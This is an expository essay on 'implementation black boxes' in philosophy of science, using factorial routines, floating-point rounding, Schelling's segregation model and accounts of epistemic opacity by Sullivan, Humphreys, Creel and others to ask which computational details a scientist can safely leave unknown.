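# Implementation black boxes: which computational details a scientist can leave unknown

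## Black boxes in science and what the terms mean

A climate scientist is building a computer model that needs factorials. The factorial of a whole number n, written n!, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, so 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. She calls a software library routine rather than writing the code herself. She passes it 5, gets back 120, and may never look at the code that did the multiplying. The routine is a black box for her because she knows its inputs and outputs but not its inner steps.

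Scientists use many black boxes without much worry, but deep neural networks trouble them more. These are layered models whose numerical weights are set by training on data rather than by their makers. Even the people who build such a network often cannot explain how it arrives at an output, and many scientists and philosophers suspect that this ignorance undermines what scientists can learn from it. By contrast, the climate scientist can use her factorial routine without knowing everything about it. She presumably has to know that it computes factorials, and she needs some reason to trust it, but she does not seem to need to know the order in which it multiplies the numbers. Philosophers of science have tried to say what separates the facts she needs from those she can ignore, and "implementation black box" is one of the terms they use to do so.

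### Function, algorithm, specification, implementation

A function is a rule that pairs each input with exactly one output, regardless of the steps used to find that output. The factorial function, for example, pairs 5 with 120. An algorithm is a definite series of steps that computes a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports that computer scientists and philosophers still disagree about the full definition of an algorithm. The computer scientist Donald Knuth's 1973 account, however, covers ordinary cases. On that account, an algorithm always stops after finitely many steps, each step is precise, and each operation is simple enough that a person could in principle carry it out with pencil and paper. Several algorithms can compute the same function, and at least two well-known ones compute the factorial.

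A specification states what a tool should compute, as its user understands it. Raymond Turner, a philosopher of computer science whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, distinguishes specifications from descriptive models by what has to change when there is a mismatch. A tool that doesn't match its specification is at fault and needs repair, whereas a model that doesn't match the thing it describes needs revision. The climate scientist's program contains both relationships. If the library routine returns 121 for 5!, the routine has a bug. If the whole model predicts warming that never comes, the model has failed to match its target phenomenon, which is the part of the world that scientists use it to predict or explain. Arithmetic settles whether the routine is correct, but only observation of the climate can settle whether the model is, and this difference is much of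 why the factorial is such an easy example.

Implementation is the way a step or an algorithm is carried out at the next level down, and so on down to code and hardware. What counts as an implementation detail depends on the level one starts from. The encyclopedia describes six levels, running from a person's intention through specification, algorithm, program and machine code to physical execution, and each level implements the ones above it. Multiplication, for example, is an implementation detail of a factorial routine, but it is the very task that an engineer designs a multiplying circuit to perform.

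### Where the term comes from

Talk of black boxes in science is much older than machine learning. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) traces one version to the philosopher Hanson, who held that a theory starts as a black box whose internals are opaque, becomes a gray box when some of its structure is visible, and ends as a glass box. On this view, science should move beyond the black box stage.

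*Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, by the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), gave black boxes a more permanent place in science. The problem it addresses was fairly new when Sullivan put the paper online, by July 2019. Philosophers of science commonly hold that simple, idealized models give more understanding than complicated ones, but more and more scientists were using deep neural networks, which are among the most complicated models. One of Sullivan's examples is Deep Patient, a network that researchers at Mount Sinai trained on the medical records of more than 700,000 people to predict diseases as different as diabetes and schizophrenia. Joel Dudley, one of its makers, said of such systems that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work." Sullivan's question is whether scientists who use such models give up understanding in exchange for accuracy.

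Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from understanding the phenomenon a scientist studies with it, and argues that ignorance about the first need not prevent understanding of the second. In her view, the main obstacle to understanding the phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to its target. She supports this with cases in which a model's workings are hidden but nobody's understanding suffers. Her examples are implementation black boxes, where a modeller knows the broad outline of an algorithm but not exactly how each step runs. In that case, Sullivan writes, "there is a black box around implementation", and the implementation is either unknown or illegible to the person concerned. Including illegible implementations broadens the idea considerably, since a scientist can have every line of the code, or every weight of a network, and still not understand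 it.

Her first case is the climate model. A modeller who wants to explain why a particular climate pattern emerged does not need to know how the computer calculated the factorials, as long as the inputs and outputs stay the same.

Her second case is the model of residential segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Two types of actor occupy a grid. If more than 70% of an actor's neighbours are of the other type, the actor moves to the nearest empty space, and the moves continue until nobody wants to move. The board ends up segregated, although no actor requires more than 30% of its neighbours to be of its own type. Schelling first ran the model with coins on a checkerboard, and programmers have since written it in many ways. Sullivan points out that someone using it to think about segregation can ignore these differences. At a higher level, the coins move in a different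 order in each run, and the modeller cannot foresee the final pattern in detail. Sullivan counts this as hidden implementation too, and considers it harmless because the explanation depends on the clustering of the whole board, not on the path of "coin-267".

Philosophers still debate what this means for machine learning. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) is one of the more recent papers to discuss Sullivan's comparison between trained models and scientific toy models like Schelling's.

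### Two uses of the label

Sullivan calls something an implementation black box because of the kind of detail it hides, whether or not that detail matters. She allows that it sometimes does. If the choice of programming language had affected whether Schelling's board became segregated, anyone explaining segregation with the model would have to know about the language. Sometimes the question is itself about the implementation, as when a programmer has to follow the state of a factorial calculation partway through, which Sullivan says only one of the two standard methods permits. She concludes that implementation black boxes can impede understanding but "are not in principle problematic."

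Sullivan kept this broad use of "implementation" when two other philosophers, Michael Tamir and Elay Shech, challenged it. They wanted to separate details that never matter, such as whether a map is in red or blue ink, from features that are more than mere implementation, such as the map's topology. In her reply, *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity* (2022), she declined to treat these as different in kind. Ink colour, programming language and the weight that a trained model gives to its various inputs can all count as implementation, and which of them is relevant depends on what somebody is trying to understand. The programming language is irrelevant to someone studying segregation but central for someone studying how software behaves in use, because some languages guard against failures that others allow. Sullivan insists only that the user know the algorithm's general goal,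 even if they don't know how it reaches that goal.

In *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences*, Kaiser, Wu and colleagues (2024) ask what a machine would have to be capable of to produce a revolutionary physical theory. They begin with scientists' discomfort with "oracles", black boxes that predict data accurately without showing how inputs and outputs are linked. Their leading example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures with superhuman accuracy but does not directly yield a theory of how proteins fold. A factorial calculator causes no such discomfort. They explain this using the scientist's epistemic perspective, which consists of the calculations, models, theories and prior knowledge that a scientist uses to understand a target phenomenon. How a routine computes factorials lies outside the perspective of an inquiry that only needs their values. They therefore call the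 calculator an implementation black box for applications in which its transparency or opacity lies outside the scientist's perspective.

That last condition is new, and it changes what the label covers. Suppose a numerical analyst wants to find out how much memory different factorial routines use, but has only a sealed copy of the routine from the climate scientist's library. The analyst needs to know how the routine multiplies. In Sullivan's usage, the routine is still an implementation black box, even though it blocks the inquiry. In Kaiser and colleagues' usage, it is an implementation black box for the climate scientist but not for the analyst, because the analyst's question brings the hidden steps inside the perspective.

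This reading is slightly charitable. Kaiser and colleagues define the perspective by the information a scientist *uses*, and a scientist cannot use information locked inside a sealed routine. Taken literally, the definition would also let a careless scientist make any tool harmless by never asking about it. To separate harmless ignorance from damaging ignorance, the perspective has to include whatever information the question requires, whether or not the scientist has it yet. Kaiser and colleagues do not always write as if they meant this. Later in the same paper, they apply the label to entire AI oracles when scientists accept them "as is" and don't try to see inside. A factorial calculator and AlphaFold 2 then get the same label for different reasons. No climate question depends on how the calculator multiplies, whereas AlphaFold 2's users have decided to value its predictions without an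 account of how it reaches them.

"Epistemic black box" is a useful name for a tool that hides something the scientist needs to know to understand or justify the result. The phrase appears in neither paper, so the division into implementation and epistemic black boxes should not be credited to Sullivan or to Kaiser and colleagues. The climate scientist's routine would become an epistemic black box if it silently rounded large factorials and the rounding was enough to shift her forecasts. Its hidden steps would still be implementation details in Sullivan's sense, but she would need to know about them.

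### The highest-level black box

Sullivan's own distinction concerns how much is hidden. At the lowest level, a programmer may know every step of a factorial algorithm except how the machine adds and multiplies. At higher levels, the modeller doesn't know larger parts of the algorithm, such as the order of moves in Schelling's model. At what Sullivan calls the highest level of implementation black boxing, all the details of the algorithm are hidden and only the inputs and outputs are known. She concedes a strong intuition that the prospects for understanding are poor at this level. If we knew only that Schelling's model takes in a board of randomly scattered dots in two colours and returns one with the dots clustered, it is hard to see how the model could explain segregation or anything else.

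She then adds that someone who has a black box that computes factorials, but doesn't know what factorials are, understands very little. For someone who already knows what factorials are, the same box "turns into a simple implementation black box that is compatible with understanding." The difference comes from the user's prior knowledge of factorials, since neither user knows how the box works inside.

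Suppose the box has returned 6 for the input 3, 24 for 4 and 120 for 5. A user who doesn't know about factorials has only a record of past behaviour, which gives her no basis for predicting the output for any other input. The formula 39n² − 255n + 420 gives the same three outputs but returns 294 for the input 6, whereas the factorial is 720. A user who knows that the box computes factorials has a specification. She can say what the box should return for 6, recognize 294 as a malfunction, and explain to a colleague what the number is used for in the climate model.

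Sullivan's remark mentions only that the user must know what factorials are, but the user must also know that this box computes them. Understanding factorials isn't enough to establish that, because a box can give three correct outputs and still go wrong at the fourth, as the rival formula does. For a library routine, the documentation and a long record of use normally fill this gap. For a box that comes with no statement of what it computes, the gap can be serious.

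In the factorial case, the climate scientist wants only the value of n!, so knowing the function is enough to answer her question. By contrast, a student of segregation who knew exactly which starting boards in Schelling's model lead to which final boards would still lack the explanation, which is that the actors move because of a mild preference about their neighbours. That preference is part of the algorithm. A user of Schelling's model can therefore leave the programming language and the path of each coin unknown, but she needs to know the rule by which the coins move.

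## One function, many algorithms

The climate scientist's library routine could contain either of two programs, and for small factorials she would get the same numbers from both. Sullivan takes the programs from the textbook *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*. Source Academy, an online platform for teaching programming, publishes the book with the original Scheme code and a JavaScript translation side by side.

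### Two ways to reach 4!

The recursive program uses the rule that n! equals n × (n − 1)!, with 1! = 1 as the stopping point. To find 4!, it first computes 3! and then multiplies the result by 4. It computes 3! and 2! the same way. The iterative program keeps a running product and a counter, both starting at 1. At each step, it multiplies the product by the counter and then adds 1 to the counter. It stops when the counter exceeds 4.

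| Recursive program | Iterative program (product, counter) |
|---|---|
| factorial(4) | 1, 1 |
| 4 × factorial(3) | 1, 2 |
| 4 × (3 × factorial(2)) | 2, 3 |
| 4 × (3 × (2 × factorial(1))) | 6, 4 |
| 4 × (3 × (2 × 1)) | 24, 5 (stop) |
| 4 × (3 × 2) | |
| 4 × 6 | |
| 24 | |

The recursive program multiplies nothing until it reaches factorial(1), when three multiplications are pending for 4!, or 99 for 100!. Its memory use grows in proportion to n, whereas the iterative program holds only three numbers: the product, the counter and the stopping limit. Source Academy explains that in hardware, an iterative process can run on a fixed set of registers, while a recursive one also needs a stack, a store that grows as the program defers tasks.

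Interrupting the two programs also gives different results. If the iterative program stops at the third row of the table, the numbers 2, 3 and 4 are enough to resume it, and the product is already a finished factorial, 2!. The recursive program's variables are not enough, because the interpreter (the software that runs the code) keeps a separate record of which multiplications are waiting. Source Academy calls this record "hidden information". A programmer with a debugger can read the interpreter's stack, although the program itself cannot output what is on it. Sullivan's claim that the recursive program's state can't be tracked partway through is therefore a little too strong.

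Someone who needs to know how much memory a factorial takes must know both the algorithm and how the language system runs it. The textbook writes its iterative program as a function that calls itself as its last step. The Scheme standard requires systems to reuse the same memory for each such call. JavaScript's standard has had the same requirement since 2015, but Source Academy reports that as of 2021 most JavaScript systems did not meet it. On those systems, the iterative program's memory use also grows with each call.

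### Where the outputs stop agreeing

In ordinary arithmetic, both programs return n! for every n. A real machine stores each number in a limited number of bits, and factorials quickly outgrow them. The largest signed 64-bit integer is 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, so 20! (2,432,902,008,176,640,000) fits but 21! does not. In Java, where integers that grow too large wrap round to the negative end of the range, either program would return −4,249,290,049,419,214,848 for 21! without warning.

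Floating-point numbers cover a wider range by giving up exactness. The usual 64-bit format keeps 53 significant binary digits and a separate power of two. Factors of two therefore use none of the 53 digits, and the format holds n! exactly as long as dividing out all the twos leaves a number less than 2⁵³, or about 9.0 × 10¹⁵. For 22! that number is 2,143,861,251,406,875, which fits. For 23! it is 23 times larger and does not fit, so the machine stores the nearest number it can, which is too big by 1,572,864. The largest factorial within the format's range is 170!, which is about 7.3 × 10³⁰⁶. For 171! the machine returns infinity.

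Both textbook programs run into these limits at the same places, and they also round in the same way. The recursive program writes down the 4 first, but the multiplications it performs are 2 × 1, then 3 × 2, then 4 × 6, in the same ascending order as the iterative program. A loop that counts down from n multiplies in the opposite order, so it rounds different intermediate products. The two orders agree up to 24! and part at 25!:

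| Method | Value of 25! |
|---|---|
| Exact | 15,511,210,043,330,985,984,000,000 |
| Ascending, 64-bit floating point | 15,511,210,043,330,986,055,303,168 |
| Descending, 64-bit floating point | 15,511,210,043,330,983,907,819,520 |

The two machine values differ by a little over two billion, which is about one part in seven quadrillion. Neither program has a bug, since each follows a correct method for computing factorials and rounds as the format requires.

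Sometimes programs disagree because their methods cover different inputs. Source Academy's *Procedures as Black-Box Abstractions* gives two procedures for squaring a number. One multiplies x by itself, and the other computes exp(2 log x). For x = 3, the logarithm is about 1.0986, doubling it gives about 2.1972, and the exponential of that is 9, apart from rounding. According to the textbook, the two procedures "should be indistinguishable" if we consider only the values they return, and the second might even be more efficient on a machine with large stored tables of logarithms. However, the second doesn't work for negative numbers, because they have no real logarithm.

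For negative numbers, however, the two procedures give different results. Multiplying −3 by itself gives 9, but −3 has no real logarithm, so in JavaScript the second procedure returns an error value meaning "not a number". A scientist who squares only lengths would never see this error, but one who squares Celsius temperatures would see it whenever the temperature was below zero. "It squares numbers" is therefore too loose a specification. It has to include which inputs the tool accepts and how accurate the output will be.

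### When two programs are the same algorithm

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no definition can sort all programs into groups so that two programs fall in the same group exactly when they express the same algorithm. The logician Richard Shore once asked for such a definition. With one, a scientist would need to know only which algorithm her tool used, and could ignore any other difference between programs.

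Blass and colleagues' leading example is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both. One version uses division. Starting from 21 and 6, it divides 21 by 6 and keeps the remainder, 3. It then divides 6 by 3, finds no remainder and returns 3. The other version keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger, going from 21 and 6 to 15 and 6, then 9 and 6, then 3 and 6, then 3 and 3, where it stops. Subtraction is slower, but a child who hasn't learned to divide can do it. It is also closer to what Euclid wrote, but most mathematicians asked for "the Euclidean algorithm" give the division version. Blass and colleagues conclude that competent people can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two.

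Translating both versions into very simple machine steps doesn't settle the disagreement, because the choice of machine can remove the difference in dispute. For example, on a Turing machine (a minimal theoretical computer) that writes the number 5 as five strokes, the natural way to divide is by repeated subtraction, so the two versions become the same program.

Blass and colleagues think that purpose matters more than differences of opinion in judging whether two algorithms are the same. When one program's output feeds a second program, a programmer can run the first program once and store everything it produces, which is fast but takes a lot of memory. She can also rerun the first program each time the second needs another character and keep only that character, which saves memory but takes longer. These are clearly different algorithms if time and memory are tight, but the choice between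 them looks like an implementation detail if there is plenty of both.

Even when one person judges sameness for one purpose, a series of changes that each seem to leave an algorithm the same can add up to what seems a different one. This is a problem because if A is the same as B, and B the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one element of a list as a "pivot" and splits the rest into those below it and those above it. Some versions use the median of three elements as the pivot. Using five or seven elements instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm. But if the sample grows to the entire list, finding the median is nearly as much work as sorting, and few people would still call the result quicksort.

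The computer scientist Noson Yanofsky takes the opposite approach in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* (2010). Yanofsky defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that are "essentially" the same, and works out the rules of sameness for a restricted class of programs. For instance, two programs that do the same two unrelated tasks in opposite orders count as one algorithm. But Yanofsky grants that sameness is "really a subjective decision" and that different rules may suit different purposes. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because Yanofsky draws a precise line without claiming that it suits every purpose, and Blass and colleagues deny that any one line does.

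This favours Sullivan over Tamir and Shech in their dispute about "mere" implementation. A scientist cannot tell whether a hidden detail is harmless by asking whether it belongs to the algorithm or only to its implementation, because the boundary between the two depends on what she wants the program for.

### A condition for ignoring the choice

A scientist can ignore which implementation she has if swapping one correct implementation for another would change the answer to her question by less than the error she can tolerate. In symbols, |A(i) − A(j)| < τ for every pair of correct implementations i and j, where A(i) is the answer she gets with implementation i and τ is the tolerable error. If the question has a yes-or-no answer, no swap may change it. This condition generalizes Sullivan's point about the programming language of Schelling's model.

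"Correct" has to be defined by the tool's specification, which somebody can state before anyone asks a question. A factorial routine's specification might promise, for example, a result within one part in a trillion for every n up to 170. If "correct" meant exactly right, no floating-point routine would be correct beyond 22!. Defining it as good enough for the question at hand would make the condition nearly empty, since any implementation that changed the answer would count as incorrect.

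Both the ascending and the descending loop meet that specification. A climate scientist who needs four significant figures can swap one for the other, provided that nothing later in her model magnifies the difference. But suppose a number theorist uses the routine to count the zeros that 25! ends in. The right answer is six, while the ascending loop's value ends in none and the descending loop's value ends in one. Both programs fail the condition for this question, and the number theorist needs exact integer arithmetic.

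In *Explanatory Autonomy*, Woodward (2018) introduces a similar idea from the philosophy of explanation, called conditional irrelevance. Roughly, a low-level detail is conditionally irrelevant to an outcome if varying it makes no further difference once the relevant higher-level facts are fixed. The order of multiplication is completely irrelevant in this sense if the fixed fact is the number the routine returns, because the climate model then runs the same way however the routine arrived at that number. The order is not quite irrelevant if the only fixed fact is that the routine meets its specification, because the two loops meet it with slightly different numbers. A scientist who hasn't looked inside usually knows the specification but not the rounding, so she needs the tolerance to cover the remaining difference.

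In *Depth*, Michael Strevens argues that a good causal explanation leaves out details that affect how a phenomenon occurs but not whether it occurs. By this test, an explanation of why a region became drier should leave out the order of multiplication. Scientists can leave out more details when they describe the phenomenon less precisely, because fewer changes to the program would alter the result "the region became drier" than the result "annual rainfall fell by 31.4 millimetres".

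### Schelling's coins and their successors

Schelling's model is a harder test than the factorial because no mathematical definition fixes what a correct version must output. Under the 30% rule as Sullivan gives it, a discontented actor moves to the closest unoccupied space. In Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), a discontented counter moves to the nearest vacant square that would satisfy it. In the main demonstration, a counter was content only if at least half of its neighbours were like itself, and like neighbours ended up outnumbering unlike ones by four to one or more. When Schelling lowered the threshold to about one-third, the ratio was below 1.5 to one, and he called the resulting segregation "slight".

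The program also has to convert a percentage into a whole number of neighbours. An actor with eight neighbours that wants 30% of them to be like itself needs three, because two would be only 25%. In Schelling's one-third experiment, two of eight were enough. Benenson and Hatna (2009) note that papers also differ over whether an actor whose neighbourhood is exactly at the threshold should stay or move. If a programmer mistakenly counted each actor as its own neighbour, two out of eight would become three out of nine, and an actor that should move under the 30% rule would stay. These details take up only a few characters of code, and a description in words can easily omit them.

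Some of the hidden details can be left unknown for almost any question about segregation. The rule only requires counting neighbours and comparing the count with a threshold. A checkerboard and a computer will finish with the same arrangement if they start from the same one and make the moves in the same order under the same rules. So will programs written in two different languages. Sullivan can therefore safely claim that a student of segregation can ignore these differences.

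Schelling judged that the order of moves affects the particular outcome "very much" but its character "not very much". He worked "by hand and eye" and did not keep strictly to any exact order, but he ran one starting arrangement twice, with 138 counters on a board of 13 by 16 squares and a demand of one-half. At the start, about 10% of the counters had no neighbours of the opposite colour. That share rose to two-thirds when he worked roughly from the upper left corner, but only to about 40% when he worked from the centre outwards.

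Two runs by hand are weak evidence, but they show how the condition works. Both orders give the same answer to whether the board becomes clearly more segregated. But the order matters if we need to know, to within ten percentage points, what share of the population ends up with no neighbours of the other colour.

Radax and Rengs (2010), in *Timing matters*, tested the order of moves more systematically. In one version of the model, every actor had exactly one turn per round, in random order. In the other, the program drew actors at random, so some had several turns in a round and others had none. They combined each version with two movement rules, under which actors could move either to any vacant square or only to an adjacent one, and ran each combination 100 times at every tolerance level. All four combinations gave the same qualitative result. The numbers also hardly differed between the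 two versions when actors could move to any vacant square, but some differences appeared at higher tolerance levels when they could move only to adjacent squares.

Modellers can't count on this robustness. *Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (2018) describes this general class of systems as highly dependent on activation order. Radax and Rengs found such dependence when they made the same changes to a model by Joshua Epstein in which agents wander, play a prisoner's dilemma with those they meet, and reproduce or die according to their winnings. In one setting, changing how the agents took turns drove the population to extinction in almost every run. They suggest that Schelling's model is more stable because it is so simple, as its actors have one rule and one actor's move doesn't depend on how another responds.

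Even in Schelling's model, letting everybody move at once would require a rule that his description doesn't include. Two actors might choose the same vacant square, and the programmer would have to decide which of them gets it.

The rule for choosing a new home makes the most difference. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compares 54 versions of this rule. The versions differ in whether actors search nearby or at random, whether they accept any vacant space or only a better or fully satisfactory one, how many spaces they can inspect, and whether several actors can share a space. In 14 versions, the board went from mixed to segregated as the actors' demands rose, as in Schelling's account. In 20, it segregated at moderate demands but stayed mixed at strong ones. In 10, it never segregated, and in the remaining 10, the result varied with how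 far the actors searched.

Most surprisingly, some boards stay mixed even when all the actors want neighbourhoods overwhelmingly like themselves. On one kind of board, actors move only to a space that fully satisfies them. A randomly mixed board has almost no such spaces, so hardly anyone moves. When Boke and colleagues let actors accept any improvement, the first few movers formed small clusters that attracted others, and the board segregated.

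The search rule also changes the demand at which segregation begins. With large neighbourhoods, reaching ten squares in every direction, and a moderately full board, segregation began at a demand of about 45% when actors searched nearby and about 35% when they searched at random. At a demand of 40%, then, the random search produces a segregated board and the nearby search a mixed one. In Boke and colleagues' explanation, an actor who moves across the board can upset others anywhere and set off further moves, whereas one who moves to the next vacant square unsettles only the area around it.

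For Schelling's original rule, with its eight-square neighbourhoods, they put the threshold at about 30%. The 30% rule that Sullivan describes is therefore almost exactly at the point where the model changes from mixed to segregated, and where small hidden differences are most likely to change the result. Near such thresholds, Boke and colleagues found settings in which the same rules sometimes segregated the board and sometimes left it close to its random start.

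If Sullivan's wording means that actors go to the closest unoccupied space whether or not it satisfies them, it describes a rule that never produced segregation in these simulations. Her version could still produce segregation, because Boke and colleagues ran that rule with the large neighbourhoods, where the nearest vacant square has nearly the same neighbours as the one an actor is leaving. With eight-square neighbourhoods, a short move changes an actor's neighbours much more. Still, a reader who programmed the model from her description would be using a different rule from Schelling's, and could not assume that the difference didn't affect the result.

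Sullivan treats the relocation rule as part of the model's algorithm, while Boke and colleagues call such choices implementation details. As Blass and colleagues would expect, the label doesn't determine whether a scientist can leave the rule unknown. To show that mild preferences could ever produce segregation, a scientist needs only one version of the model in which they do, even if they don't in other versions. But a scientist who wants to know how strong the preferences must be has to know how the actors search, what they will accept and how large a neighbourhood they consider.

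## Opacity relative to what a scientist knows

The programmer who wrote a Schelling model knows its search rule, but a colleague who downloads the finished program may not. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) gave an influential definition of opacity that depends on the user in this way.

### Humphreys's definition

Humphreys defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know at that time "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process". Whether a process is opaque can therefore vary with the person, the time and the choice of relevant elements.

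Opacity can change over time because people learn things. Some models have equations that nobody can solve exactly, so scientists have to simulate them. Humphreys points out that if mathematicians found exact solutions, the relation between such a model and its application would no longer be opaque, even though the model itself would not have changed.

Humphreys illustrates relevance with mathematical proofs. One reader may regard a step as part of what justifies the theorem, while another finds it so trivial that the proof could omit it. He says the relevant elements depend on the kind of process, but he gives no general test of relevance.

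Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, on which a process is essentially opaque to a person if that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all its relevant elements. He thinks most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand such fast and complex computations. He dismisses as a fantasy the reply that people could in principle do everything in a simulation without computers. By contrast, if a short factorial routine is opaque to the climate scientist at all, she can fix that by reading a few lines of code.

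### Which facts, and for whom

Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies Humphreys's definition to machine-learning systems and argues that people in different roles need to know different elements. One example is a program that estimates the risk of a bank loan. The teller who types in the applicant's details has to know to enter the date of birth with the year first. The employee who decides on the loan has to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. A regulator needs to find out whether the program associates a foreign birthplace with risk. An engineer who wants to change the program's behaviour needs to know which internal variables produce it.

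Some of these people don't need to look inside the program. The employee who decides on the loan needs to know how the number relates to the applicant's finances, which is a fact about the program's connection to the world. The climate scientist doesn't need to look inside either if she only needs to know that her routine computes factorials and what her model uses them for.

Zednik describes a relevant element as one that a person knows and can cite to explain the output. Taken literally, this definition would make opacity impossible, because a person would already know every relevant element. The definition makes sense if a relevant element is one that the person could cite to explain the output if they knew it.

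Unlike Zednik, who distinguishes between people, Creel describes three kinds of knowledge in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*. Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For a factorial routine, these might be knowing that it uses the iterative method, how its code updates the product and the counter, and whether the number overflowed when it ran last night.

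Creel argues that a scientist can have any one of these without the others. Climate models contain many "kludges", local fixes that keep the model working but have no basis in theory, and these can obscure the overall algorithm even from people who can read the code. A programmer may know which algorithm she wants but misunderstand how a ready-made Python integration function treats her data, so the function does a different calculation from the one she expected and returns a number without raising an error. In telescopes carried by balloons, cosmic rays can flip individual bits and corrupt the data, and a scientist who knew only the algorithm and the code would have trouble finding the error.

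A computation may remain opaque to a scientist who has a complete record of its steps. Humphreys suggested in earlier work that a computation would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine every step. Creel replies that a long program may have more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, and that checking them one by one doesn't show how they combine to produce the result. Creel doesn't consider speed the obstacle, since people can study the record of a fast calculation afterwards. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, imagines a scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. Susan may know that a variable rose above 1 at some step without grasping which earlier values caused this, or what would have happened if one of them had been different.

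### The distinction in symbols

Neither Sullivan nor Kaiser and colleagues state their distinction formally. The following sketch is a reconstruction, which combines it with Humphreys's definition.

Take a tool, a person, a time and a question. Let E be the set of all facts about the tool, including what it computes, which algorithm it uses, how its steps fit together, and how it ran on a given occasion. Let K be the facts in E that the person knows at that time, and let H be the rest, which are hidden from her. Let R be the facts in E that she needs to know to answer the question and justify the answer. Provided that something is hidden, there are two possibilities:

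| Condition | Kind of black box |
|---|---|
| H ∩ R = ∅ (nothing hidden is relevant) | Implementation black box |
| H ∩ R ≠ ∅ (something hidden is relevant) | Epistemic black box |

E contains facts rather than steps because, as Beisbart objects, Humphreys leaves it unclear what it means to know an "element". It could mean knowing that a step exists, what it does, what its inputs and outputs are, or whether its result is correct. The sketch treats each of these as a separate fact that the person may or may not know. Code she has but can't understand adds almost nothing to K, so the implementations that Sullivan calls illegible count as hidden.

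The sketch also covers Sullivan's example of two people using a box that computes factorials. The fact that it computes factorials is relevant to both users, but it is hidden only from the one who doesn't know what factorials are. The box is therefore an epistemic black box only for that user.

A tool is opaque to a person in Humphreys's sense when that person doesn't know some relevant fact, which is also what makes it an epistemic black box. So a pure implementation black box is not opaque in his sense, however many details it hides. This sounds odd because many philosophers describe such tools as opaque but harmless. Sullivan says she is concerned with Humphreys's notion, but she describes it as the extent to which a process is inaccessible to scientists, leaving out the word "relevant". Kaiser and colleagues call all black boxes epistemically opaque, and measure transparency by how far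 a theory that scientists can grasp could represent the process.

These philosophers can all agree that the climate scientist may use her factorial routine. But they use "opaque" differently, and the difference matters for the claim that opacity need not prevent understanding. If "opaque" means inaccessible, the claim is plausible and the factorial routine supports it. The claim contradicts itself if "opaque" has Humphreys's meaning and the relevant facts are those that understanding requires.

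The sketch simplifies by treating R as a single set, as if each fact were either needed or not. Often a scientist needs only one of several facts. For example, she could justify relying on a floating-point factorial routine by knowing a proof that its errors are small, or by having compared all its outputs from 1! to 170! with the exact values. A more careful version would list every sufficient set of facts and call the tool an implementation black box if she knows all the facts in at least one set.

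Humphreys's definition is also all-or-nothing, since one missing fact is enough to make a process opaque. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues that opacity comes in degrees, and Beisbart agrees. The number of missing facts would be a poor measure, because it depends on how finely we divide the process. A more useful measure would be how widely the answer could vary given what the scientist knows. A hidden detail that could change a rainfall forecast by 50 millimetres makes the model more opaque to a forecaster than a thousand details that together could change it by one millimetre.

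### One library, three people

Suppose a numerical library has a routine for weighted averages that multiplies each number in a list by a weight and adds up the products. Three people have the same sealed copy and the same documentation, which states what the routine computes but not how.

| Person | Question | Hidden fact at issue | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate scientist | What is the average temperature in the model, to a hundredth of a degree? | The order of the additions | Implementation black box |
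| Numerical analyst | How fast can rounding errors grow as the list gets longer? | The order of the additions | Epistemic black box |
| Chip designer | Will a new processor return exactly the same averages as the old one? | The machine instructions used | Epistemic black box |

The climate scientist is averaging temperatures over a million grid cells, with weights proportional to the cells' areas. Her temperatures are in kelvin, so the weighted values are all positive. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding them one after another produces an error of at most about one part in nine billion, or about 0.00000003 degrees for an average near 288 kelvin. Other sensible orders do at least as well, so she doesn't need to know which one the routine uses.

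The analyst needs to know the order in which the routine adds the products. If it adds them one after another, the largest possible error grows in proportion to the length of the list. If it adds them in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, a million products take 20 rounds, and the largest possible error is nearly 50,000 times smaller. But the analyst can ignore how the processor's circuits carry out each addition, as long as they round the results as the arithmetic standard requires.

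The chip designer has to know which instructions the routine uses, but she doesn't need to know that the numbers are temperatures. *Numerical Replication of Computer Simulations* notes that some processors can multiply and add in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once, whereas separate instructions round twice. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might have to compute 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. The exact product is 1.0201. With separate instructions, the machine rounds this to 1.02 and then returns 0. With the fused instruction, it subtracts before rounding and returns 0.0001. Neither result comes from a fault, but the designer can't predict whether two processors will agree without knowing which instructions they receive.

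The climate scientist's verdict changes if she moves her whole model to a new computer and wants to check that it still works. According to *HECT* (2020), two runs of the Community Earth System Model, a large American climate model, give results identical to the last bit when they have the same starting conditions and computing infrastructure. If she also requires identical results from the new computer, the order of the additions and the fused instructions become relevant, because either could change the results.

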